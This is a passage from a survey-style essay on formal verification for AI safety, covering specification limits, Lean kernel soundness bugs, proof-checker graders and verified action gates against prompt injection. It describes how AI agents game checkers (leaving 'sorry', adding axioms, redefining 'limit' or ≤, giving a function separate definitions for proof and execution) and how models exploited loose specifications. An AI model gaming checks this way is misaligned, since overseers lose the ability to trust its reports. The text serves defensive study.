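Programmers have encoded some laws. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for statutes that amount to calculations. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and put each piece of code next to the passage it implements. As in statutes, a general rule comes first and exceptions override it. French family allowances, for example, normally start with the second child, but in the overseas departments they start with the first. If two exceptions apply and the law doesn't rank them, the program reports a conflict. While encoding the French family benefits, the team found a bug in the official implementation.

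A Catala program could serve as a specification for the software that a benefits office runs. But even a statute about money leaves gaps, such as when to round an amount, and whoever writes the code has to fill them. Unless a lawyer checks these choices, the programmer alone decides what the law requires in those cases.

Compliance with laws about behaviour is harder to prove because their main terms often don't describe a calculation. Legislators use "reasonable" so that a court can judge situations nobody foresaw. Replacing the word with a number, such as a maximum reaction time for a driver, makes it possible to prove compliance, but someone has to choose the number, and it will be wrong in some situations.

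Whether a system causes "harm" often depends on what happens after it acts. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong context, so a developer can't tell from a chatbot's answer alone whether it will misinform anyone.

"Discriminate" has the opposite problem, because it has several precise definitions that conflict. Suppose a bank uses AI to reject loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In both groups, the AI rejects 80% of those who would default, and 80% of its rejections are correct. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally. But in the first group it rejects 10 of the 50 people who would have repaid (20%), and in the second it rejects 4 of the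 80 (5%). An applicant who would repay is therefore four times as likely to be rejected in the first group. No system can make all three measures equal if the default rates differ and it rejects some people who would default and some who would repay. Given reliable data about the applicants, a developer could prove compliance with a chosen definition, but choosing the definition is a political decision.

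Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental as well as practical limits. Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This result is weak evidence about any particular rule, because finding proofs is even harder in general, yet AI systems still find many.

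### Proofs about the physical world

Even a precise rule can fail in the physical world if the world model behind the proof is wrong. Take two cars on a motorway, both travelling at speed v. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The car behind reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes too. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

```
v·ρ  +  v² / (2·b_rear)  −  v² / (2·b_front)
```

where b_rear and b_front are the rates at which the two cars slow down. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 15 + 75 − 56.25, or about 34 metres. Engineers can prove that a car's software always keeps this distance. But if worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking rate to 4, it needs about 71 metres, and a car that keeps the proven distance will crash. The proof contains no error, but its model of the tyres was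 wrong.

Dickson argues that this problem defeats most of what advocates of provable safety hope for. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of such missions. The worst threats from AI involve systems far more complicated than a lander. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, researchers would need detailed initial measurements of a human body and would have to simulate it for years. In 2022, they could simulate one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications before superintelligence arrives.

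His distinction between proving and specifying has held up well. AI has become far better at proofs since 2024, while SWE-Proof found that specifications were the bottleneck. However, Claude wrote acceptable specifications for more than half of the issues, so AI can already help somewhat with specifying.

In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro suggested that a DNA synthesiser could require a digital signature from an organisation that has approved the sequence, rather than work out for itself whether an arbitrary sequence is dangerous. Engineers would prove that the synthesiser makes nothing without a signature. That is a much more realistic goal, because the proof needs a model of the synthesiser but not of the human body. It also leaves people to decide what is harmful, and they can get it wrong. However, Dickson was criticising a goal that Omohundro had endorsed, since his 2023 manifesto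 with Tegmark did call for designs that were provably safe for humans.

Another commenter explained that it is much easier to prove that a program withstands attacks than to prove that it will never harm anything else, because the second proof requires a description of everything the program might affect, not just of the program itself. An apparently innocent series of requests could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, and the person writing the proof has no way to list all such bugs.

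Omohundro also suggested writing the design rules for bridges in Lean, so that anyone could check that a design follows them. A commenter objected that these rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. This is the problem of the two accounts again, and an AI system can search through far more designs than a human engineer. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He proposed proving safety against every attack in a specified class. But people still have to specify that class, and an attacker will look for something outside it.

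A third disagreement was about how strong the guarantees need to be. One commenter pointed out that the guaranteed safe AI framework allows for a small probability of failure. Dickson answered that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be too high, and that a weak guarantee would need nearly as detailed a model as a strong one. Tegmark has also asked for less than certainty. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as medicines are illegal without them. But drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, without having to model the whole body, so medicines are a good precedent for requiring figures but not for requiring proofs.

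Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, says he likes formal verification but doubts that world models solve anything. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that they only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. The two approaches are compatible, since a list of threats is also the best starting point for deciding what a model must include.

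Self-driving cars show what a careful guarantee might look like. The post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes letting a neural network drive while simple, proven code blocks any command that would break a set of formal driving rules. The rules define safe driving as not causing accidents, so a car hit by a drunk driver still counts as having driven safely. The sensors have measured failure rates instead of proofs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where a car may meet deer, toddlers and vehicles that did not exist when engineers designed it. He proposed stating all assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce them. The post's author agreed and added the bracketed words to the title.

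### Who may write the rules?

The driving rules in that proposal came from the industry. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to define the minimum requirements for every self-driving car. They had the necessary expertise, but they worked at Mobileye, which develops technology for such cars and had a commercial interest in what the rules required. A rule that assumes weaker brakes requires longer gaps and makes the cars slower, and a rule based on blame protects the manufacturer in a way that a rule based on injuries would not.

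An AI system that drafts its own specification creates a similar conflict, even if it has no goals of its own. Developers train models to succeed, and a weak specification makes success easier. In Tan's experiments, models earned rewards by exploiting loose specifications. SWE-Proof suggests that honest mistakes are also a problem. Banning AI from drafting specifications would be impractical because people don't have time to write every formal specification themselves. But the system or company being checked shouldn't decide alone what must be proved.

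One way to make a draft specification more trustworthy is to collect programs that it must reject. For the spending gate, these would include the gate that refuses everything, the gate that ignores the running total, and the pair of gates with separate accounts. SWE-Proof includes more than 16,000 sample programs for its 500 issues and labels each one with the verdict that the specification should produce. About a third are correct programs that the specification must accept, which guards against rules that are too strong. A regulator could keep some of its examples secret so that nobody can tailor a specification to them. This method catches only mistakes that someone has already thought of.

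Feng and colleagues test a specification before anyone writes the program. An AI model supplies about ten inputs with the correct answers. The software checks that the specification allows each input and accepts its answer, then tries other answers at random to see whether the specification accepts those too. In the example of the rotated list, the input 1, 2, 3 should produce "true". The software finds that the draft specification also accepts "false" and sends the draft back. On Verina, this process produced specifications that were accurate 97.4% of the time. But testing whether the specification accepts other answers works only if each input has exactly one correct answer, and a safety rule usually permits many different actions.

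Independent drafts can expose a disagreement about what a rule means. Suppose one team formalises the spending limit per account and another formalises it per agent. An attempt to prove the two versions equivalent will fail, and a search for counterexamples can find the day with payments of 600 and 500 from separate accounts. The company then has to decide which version it wants. Separate drafts helped in SWE-Proof, where two of the three formal versions of one task passed the checks but were withdrawn after a later review because they described the old code as doing something it never did. If the same model writes every draft, however, they may all omit the same thing.

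People also have to read the result. A typical SWE-Proof specification file is only 100 to 150 lines long, including a sample program, so a specialist can review it. But Ma and colleagues could not check every file by hand and inspected only some. Reviewers who can't read formal logic could look at concrete cases instead. A company's finance director may not understand `day_safe`, but will object on learning that it lets the agent spend 2,000 within two minutes of midnight.

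Regulators could combine these checks by letting developers and their AI systems propose a specification, paying outsiders to find harmful programs that meet it, and making the final decision themselves. They would also need the power to change the specification later. When someone discovers a loophole such as the second account, every existing proof remains valid, so the systems will keep passing until the regulator amends the specification and requires new proofs.

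## How can a proof pass the checker and still mislead?

Suppose `day_safe` captures exactly what the company wants from its spending limit, and Lean accepts an agent's proof of it. The company can still lose money in two ways. Lean may have accepted a proof of something false, or the theorem may be true of a different gate from the one that handles the payments.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

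| Layer | What must hold | How it could fail for the spending gate |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts only proofs that follow the rules of the logic | A missing check lets a false theorem through |
| Axioms | The proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms | An extra axiom simply asserts that the gate is safe |
| Statement | Lean accepted the theorem the company had in mind | `day_safe` keeps its name, but `limit` now means 1,000,000 |
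| Compiler | The machine code does what the definition of `gate` describes | A compiler bug drops the comparison with the limit |
| Match with the running code | The proved gate is the one that handles payments | The server runs last month's version, or a hand-written copy in another language |
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as specified | A flipped bit in memory changes the running total |

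The kernel, the axioms and the statement matter when someone checks the proof, while the compiler and the match with the running code matter when the gate runs. Hardware matters at both stages. Rechecking the proof on a second machine guards against a fault in the first, but it can't protect the gate from a bit that flips while the gate is adding up payments. Attackers can sometimes cause such flips. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

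### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is the layer people worry about least, because it is small and many experts have studied it, but it failed publicly in the summer of 2026.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

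The Lean developers later published an account of the fault, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts. The bug concerned inductive types, which are data types whose definitions list the ways to build their values. A family tree, for example, could be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This type is "nested" because it appears inside another type, the list. For a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that. But some types take a parameter that none of their values use, and such a parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it.

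Kumar's file contained a malformed expression in that unchecked place and used it to prove `False`, which is never true. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture or the safety of a gate that approves every request.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the software that translates source text for the kernel checks those parameters. Kumar's file got around this check by using metaprogramming (code that runs while Lean processes a file) to send the definition straight to the kernel. nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug made it accept this malformed expression. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean's kernel, but the disproof had passed an older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

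On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. The exploit is now a standard test for Lean checkers. Of the 19 programs listed in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 reject it, while an old version of the official kernel accepts it.

### How much do extra kernels help?

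The Collatz bug was one of several. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the developers had fixed another a week earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September they removed three more ways to prove `False`, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported with the help of the company's internal models.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes how these worked. One was a bug in memory management, not logic. Lean counts how many places use each piece of data, so it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits and wrapped round after about four billion uses. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to make Lean free data that was still in use, and turn the resulting corruption into a false proof. Another bug made the kernel skip a safeguard when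 it could not work out whether an expression was a proposition. nanoda also accepted the false proof built on that bug.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too. The usual defence is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This argument is good for accidents but weaker against someone who searches for bugs, since Kumar's file combined two different bugs and one of Selsam's worked on both kernels. Kernels may also be less independent than they look. The Collatz bug affected lean4lean because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel.

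Each additional kernel still makes an attack harder, as long as people keep it up to date. All of these exploits required a deliberately constructed input, so an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one by chance. When Lean's kernel accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August, it probably still had the bugs that were fixed in September. Those bugs are a reason to recheck important old proofs with new kernels, though they cast little doubt on this one.

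### When the proof relies on compiled code

Vero's grader rejected proofs about `base58` that relied on Lean's compiler. Lean allows proofs to use the compiler, which can be much faster than calculating in the kernel, but records this as an extra axiom. Such a proof also depends on every fast replacement that a programmer has supplied for a Lean function.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw the security firm found in a Lean function that extracts part of a text string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction in a few lines. The editor displayed the blue check marks that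 normally indicate a finished proof. The kernel was working correctly, and the list of axioms included the extra axiom. The Lean team merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

An honest programmer can create the same kind of mismatch by replacing part of the gate with a faster version in C.

### How an AI system can cheat a checker

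Training on a checker's verdict reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including a worthless proof, whether or not the model "intended" to deceive anyone.

The crudest cheat is to leave a `sorry` in a lemma that the final theorem uses. Lean warns about the lemma but still shows check marks next to the theorem. A model can also declare the difficult part as an axiom. Listing the theorem's axioms exposes both cheats, because Lean records `sorry` as an axiom. In a December 2025 discussion, Jason Rute said he would not ban extra axioms altogether, since one might stand for a known result that is too hard to formalise, but he estimated that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

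The list of axioms doesn't show changes to definitions. An agent could raise `limit`, or redefine the symbol ≤ so that every comparison is true. The gate would then approve everything, and `day_safe` would still have a valid proof. Rute mentions the simpler trick of making the theorem apply to no cases by putting contradictory assumptions before it, where a reader may overlook them.

A subtle way to cheat is to give a function one definition for the proof and another for the computer to run. Ye and colleagues saw this while building Vero, when an agent had to write and verify a program that finds the length of the shortest route through a network. For the proof, the agent defined the function as "the length of the shortest route, if there is one", without saying how to find it. It then attached an ordinary algorithm for the computer to run. The proof was trivial and established nothing about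 the algorithm. Tests did not expose the trick, because the algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks tried. A stricter specification would not have helped either, because if a specification allows only one right answer, a function defined as that answer always meets it.

Vero's grader screens for these cheats in stages. It starts with a fresh copy of the project, inserts only the passages the agent was allowed to write, and compiles the result. This discards any changes the agent made to the specifications or the supplied definitions. The grader then lists the axioms behind each theorem and rejects any beyond the standard three, unless people approved them in advance. Finally, fixed rules and an AI judge check for suspicious new definitions, and the grader rejects any implementation that attaches a separate executable version. The AI judge is the weakest part, because it can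 make kinds of mistakes that the mechanical checks can't.

The grader rejected 368 results because of their axioms. Most of these may not have been attempts to deceive, since the most common cause of rejection was the compiler shortcut, which agents often used to prove true claims.

### Checking a proof from a stranger

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. The check marks and the list of axioms are enough for a colleague's work. A tool called lean4checker also runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that code added without having them checked.

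A determined attacker can defeat all of these, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. A malicious file could change the company's own copy of `day_safe`, so that the company compares the proof with the wrong theorem.

The Lean developers wrote comparator for this situation. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the company writes the theorem in a trusted file with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the agent supplies a second file with the proof filled in. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data. It checks that the two theorem statements and all the definitions they use match, so a changed `limit` would fail. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then passes the proof to Lean's kernel and, optionally, to nanoda.

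The company still has to trust its own file, the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and at least one of the kernels. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the Collatz exploit got past comparator, because comparing statements cannot detect a fault in the kernel. According to its *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), at least one of the bugs fixed in August could also get past comparator unless the user ran an external checker as well.

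Comparator also guarantees less when the trusted file leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a competition asks whether a conjecture is true and lets the solver define the answer. The solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Reservoir therefore advises that a person or another program always examine such definitions.

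AI-written software usually falls under this exception. If the agent writes both the gate and the proof, the company has no trusted definition of `gate` to compare with the agent's. It has to rely on theorems such as `day_safe` and `gate_useful` to exclude bad gates, and it needs a separate check that the gate it runs is the one in the theorems.

### Proofs that nobody can read

If the kernel is sound, a reviewer can concentrate on the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms, instead of reading all 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof. Checking the axioms takes a moment. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and needs only whole numbers, addition, powers and comparison.

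Statements about software depend on far more definitions. The theorems about Signal's encryption rely on formal descriptions of the processor, Linux and the cryptography. Each of these definitions uses others, and a mistake in a low-level one can change what the theorem means. The guide *Adversarial inputs* warns that an attacker could alter a low-level definition that no referee will examine. The proof checker's kernel would accept the new definition because it breaks no rule of logic.

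Mathematicians who use Mathlib have some protection against wrong definitions, because so many theorems rely on its definitions that someone is likely to notice an error. The definitions behind a new compliance rule haven't been used that widely. Reviewers can test them by proving simple facts that should obviously be true, for example that the gate approves a first request for 600, or that at least one situation satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions.

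An exploit is also harder to find in a long proof. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether an exploit will go unnoticed. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. He expects training to produce models that cheat, and doubts that people will catch every trick.

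Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks investigators have the advantage. The exported proof contains no executable code, so investigators can safely examine it with their own tools. Exploits also tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes out Kumar's malformed definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas admits he gave less thought to mistakes in the trusted statement.

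The Collatz case favours Thomas, since Max himself says that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. But people reviewed it because it was supposed to settle a famous problem. A false proof that a spending gate works would not attract that attention, because everyone would already expect the gate to work, so routine checks would have to catch it.

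## Can a system prove that each action obeys a rule?

A gate like the one on spending can limit an AI model's actions without any proof about the model itself. The proof is about the gate or the action, so it holds even if the model is unreliable or hostile.

These designs come in two forms. With a verified gate, engineers prove once that the gate applies its policy correctly to every possible request. With per-action proofs, the agent or a separate program supplies a proof for each request, and the gate checks it.

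### One payment through both gates

Suppose an agent has spent 600 of its daily 1,000 and asks to pay a supplier 300.

A verified gate like the one in *LEANGUARD* approves the payment because the new total of 900 is within the limit. It relies only on the company's own records, so hiding "the finance director has already approved this" in an invoice's text doesn't affect the gate's decision.

The gate reserves the 300 in its journal before the payment goes out, so it checks a second request arriving a moment later against a total of 900. If the payment service crashes without answering, the gate keeps the reservation because the money may already have left. Reservations also solve simultaneous requests, provided the gate checks and reserves in one uninterrupted step.

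With per-action proofs, the gate writes down a claim about this particular payment:

```lean
theorem payment_ok : 600 + 300 ≤ limit := by decide
```

The agent supplies the part after `:=`. Here `decide` is enough, because it makes Lean check whether the comparison is true. The kernel checks the proof and the gate releases the payment. If the agent had requested 500, the claim would have been false, so no valid proof would have existed.

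The gate has to write the claim, because an agent that could choose the claim might prove that 0 + 300 is within the limit. The proof can also go out of date. If another payment of 200 goes through while the agent is working, the total becomes 800, and a proof about a total of 600 no longer shows that the payment is within the limit.

For a spending limit, the gate could just add two numbers instead of checking a proof. Per-action proofs are more useful when a rule is hard to decide but a proof is easy to check. Suppose the agent wants to install a program that will pay invoices by itself, and the policy requires that the program never exceed the limit, whatever invoices arrive. No gate can decide this correctly for every program, but the agent could attach a proof like `day_safe`. This would be proof-carrying code with an AI system as the producer. However, the gate must reject a harmless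 program if the agent can't find the proof.

### Verified gates in tests

The main theorem in *LEANGUARD* is that, for every policy and every history of events, the code that applies the rules allows a request exactly when the mathematical definition of the policy does. The history matters because a rule can refer to the past, for example by allowing the agent to pay an invoice only if it has opened that invoice earlier. If a record that the policy needs is missing or malformed, the gate refuses the request.

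The researchers tested the gate with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading models. One benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company. An AI tool drafted formal versions of the written policies and people corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The other benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can manipulate an agent, either directly through its instructions or indirectly through material it reads. The gate used for these figures showed the agent which rule a refused request had broken.

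| Measure | No gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero in the first row follows from the design, because the researchers counted violations of the same policy that the gate enforces. The small overall drop in completed τ²-bench tasks could be due to chance, although success on the shop's tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%.

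Success on harmless DTap tasks collapsed because the researchers let agents read records but not change anything. In the finance tasks, the success rate fell from 35.6% to zero for attacks and from 86.7% to zero for harmless tasks. Such a gate satisfies `day_safe` but not `gate_useful`. The phone company's tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. Agents still completed about 75% of the harmless tasks there, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

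Agents often repeat a request that was refused without a reason. On τ²-bench, naming the broken rule cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The researchers also built a search that edits a refused request and proves that the policy allows the new version. For instance, if an agent has spent 600 and asks for 500, the search could propose 400, provided a smaller payment still serves the purpose.

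They ran this search afterwards on recorded refusals, so the agents never received its suggestions. Of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the request, the search found a provably allowed edit for 88. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds per refusal, and checking a repair took a median of 8 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to stop a system from proving that each action obeys a simple rule. But a live system would have to keep Lean and its library loaded, because loading them took most of the 43 to 50 seconds needed to compile a file of these proofs.

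### Governance layers proved in Rocq

A gate on payments does little if the agent can reach the bank through another tool. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) describes a layer that covers every tool at once. The layer is part of Mashin, which McCann's own company makes for running AI workflows. A Mashin program can't act directly and can only issue 14 kinds of directives, such as calling a language model, storing data or contacting a website. The layer runs four checks before each directive and records the result afterwards. If a check fails, the formal model goes into an endless loop that has no outside effects.

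The Rocq development contains 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines. The main theorem is that every program run through the layer satisfies `gov_safe`, a property that is supposed to mean the program acts on the outside world only with authorisation.

That property is weaker than it sounds, because its printed definition permits outside actions once any check has taken place, whatever the result. A layer would satisfy it even if it made a payment that the check had refused, or checked only the first payment. Anyone who relied on the main theorem alone could therefore approve a defective layer. Mashin's layer has neither defect, because it is defined to check every directive and stop after a refusal. A separate theorem also states that a refused directive causes no outside action.

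A companion paper, McCann's *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), proves that if every check succeeds, a program computes the same result with the layer as without it. If a check fails, the program never returns a result.

The policies in this second paper combine trust levels and permissions using "and", "or" and "not". They can specify whether a program may contact the payment service, but they can't refer to the amount. Checking a policy always gives an answer, but the policies cover only simple questions. McCann illustrates the limit with two programs that both begin with a memory operation. One program stops and the other runs forever, and a policy applied to one directive at a time can't distinguish them.

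The theorems assume that Rocq's kernel and libraries are sound, that the software in use implements the layer faithfully, and that nothing affects the world except through directives. To test the second assumption, McCann compared the formal specification with working software on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th exposed a bug in which one part of the software called the permission to run commands by a name that another part did not recognise. After the fix, the specification and the software agreed on every input. The paper is inconsistent about which software was tested. Most of it describes a comparison with the deployed software, but its list of limitations mentions only a simpler reference version.

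The layer added no measurable delay in 50 runs. The median time was 0.23 milliseconds with the layer and 0.24 without it.

### Proofs that the agent supplies

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro makes the most ambitious proposal for per-action proofs, developing the provable contracts from his 2023 manifesto with Tegmark. Each party would submit a proposed action with a proof that the contract allows it, and the contract would carry out the action if and only if the proof passed verification. Today's smart contracts must specify a response to every situation, whereas a provable contract would state only the constraints and let the AI system choose the action. It could also bind several parties, for example in an auction or an election.

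Omohundro offers this as an alternative to having a person approve each action. He argues that people are too slow to supervise very capable AI, which could also manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. People would write the rules instead, and a standards body such as the US agency NIST could publish contracts for others to reuse. Omohundro describes no working contract, and he acknowledges that someone would have to fit such contracts into existing law.

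The proposal depends on AI systems being able to prove what they do on demand. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies this ability in a very simple setting. A "self-proving model" gives an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier that the answer is right, in some cases over several rounds of questions. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is hard to fool.

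The guarantee has two parts. The verifier is sound if, for every input and every possible model, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*. This holds even for a model with unlimited computing power and full access to the verifier's algorithm. A model is β-self-proving if, on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. On those inputs, the model is therefore correct with probability at least β − *s*.

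Soundness is more useful than average accuracy to someone who has to act on one particular answer. A model that is right 99% of the time may be wrong this time, and its average accuracy doesn't help the user notice the error. A sound verifier will probably catch it.

Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 30 and 42 it is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 3 and −2, and the verifier checks two facts:

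```
6 divides both 30 and 42
3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6
```

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model wrongly answered 3, no valid pair would exist, because every integer combination of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer in this experiment, so *s* is zero.

They trained small models with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000.

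| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A gate that required proofs from the model in the second row would refuse about 40% of the model's answers, although nearly all of them are correct. An operator would need to train the model better or find another way to handle the refusals. Reinforcement learning helped but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for learning from examples.

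Arithmetic is an easy case because each question has one right answer and a short proof. The method also requires a hand-written verifier and a separately trained model for each task.

### A record of what was proved

A checked proof may come into question later, for instance when someone finds a bug in the checker. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for such cases. An authority publishes a formal rule, the AI system returns its output with a proof, and an independent validator checks the proof. Before acting on the output, the user adds an entry to a ledger whose entries nobody can delete. The entry covers the question, the rule, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time.

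The ledger holds a cryptographic commitment to these details. Outsiders can't read the details from it, and the user can't change them afterwards but can reveal them to an auditor. An auditor who learned that one version of a checker accepted false proofs could find the payments that had relied on it. A company also couldn't make a payment and produce the proof only after a complaint.

Avni and colleagues built examples for calculating tax, checking an autonomous vehicle's compliance and making recommendations transparent. The scheme works only for rules that a computer can always decide. It does not cover free-form prose, and it can't establish that the inputs are genuine or that the published rule is the right one. The ledger also can't stop a company from acting without making an entry. To prevent that, the payment service would have to require a valid entry before moving any money.

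### What gets past a gate

A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. In *LEANGUARD*, 289 attacks on DTap succeeded despite the gate, though the gate approved no calls that changed anything in those attacks. The harm came from what the agents said, such as a misreported bill, a request for card details under a false pretext, or a manipulated diagnosis. For attacks on the customer-service and travel agents that required only a harmful reply, the gate reduced the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

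Tools that can do almost anything are another difficulty. The gate refused 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, and nearly half of these were general shell commands. Refusing them is safe, but coding agents do much of their work through such commands, so their operators would need to confine the commands in a sandbox or write a detailed model of what each one does.

A company could send the agent's words through a gate as well, but then a machine has to interpret them. Amazon sells such a service. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that an AI system's responses follow a company's rules. The customer's policy contains logical rules and a list of variables, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. Language models have to translate the response into logical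 form before the rules can be applied to it.

Suppose the rule is that payments above 250 need approval, and a chatbot tells an employee that a payment of 300 doesn't. If the translating model records the claim correctly, the check finds the contradiction. If it records the amount as 30, the check confirms that a payment of 30 doesn't need approval, which is true but isn't what the chatbot said. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the translation. AWS tells customers to test both the rules and the accuracy of the translation with sample questions and answers.

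Rules about purpose are harder still. Under the rule "Pay only for goods the company needs", a gate cannot determine from a payment request whether the goods are needed. The company can instead require a matching purchase order and an approved supplier, and prove that the gate enforces both. A fraudulent supplier who gets onto the approved list and has a matching order will still receive the 300.

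The gate also relies on some facts it cannot verify. In the τ²-bench tests, a separate language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a purchase. An audit in *LEANGUARD* found some incorrect confirmations, including one that did not respect the customer's payment limit. In each case, the gate enforced its policy correctly but relied on consent the customer had not given. A real confirmation screen would remove that source of error, though an agent might still persuade a customer to confirm.

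## Can a developer prove which model ran and how it was trained?

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that the model behind a spending agent ignores fake instructions in invoices. That finding is of little use if the company then runs a different model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without customers noticing. The provider can switch to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights less precisely, drop the start of a long conversation, or reuse its answer to a similar question. Customers can compare a sample of replies with those of the genuine model, but according to Song, such comparisons fail if the provider substitutes 20% of replies or fewer.

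Rules may also depend on how much computing power or what data a developer used to train a model, and nobody can reliably determine either from the finished weights.

A developer could publish a fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. A cryptographic proof of computation can then show that those weights produced a particular reply, which the fingerprint alone can't.

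### From the weights to the certificate

The process has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which serves as the fingerprint without revealing them.
2. The model runs on the prompt, and software records the intermediate numbers.
3. The software encodes the run as equations. If a weight of 3 multiplies an input of 4, for instance, an equation requires the result to be 12.
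4. The software commits to the recorded numbers, answers random checks on the equations, and packs the answers into a certificate.
5. The recipient's software checks the certificate against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

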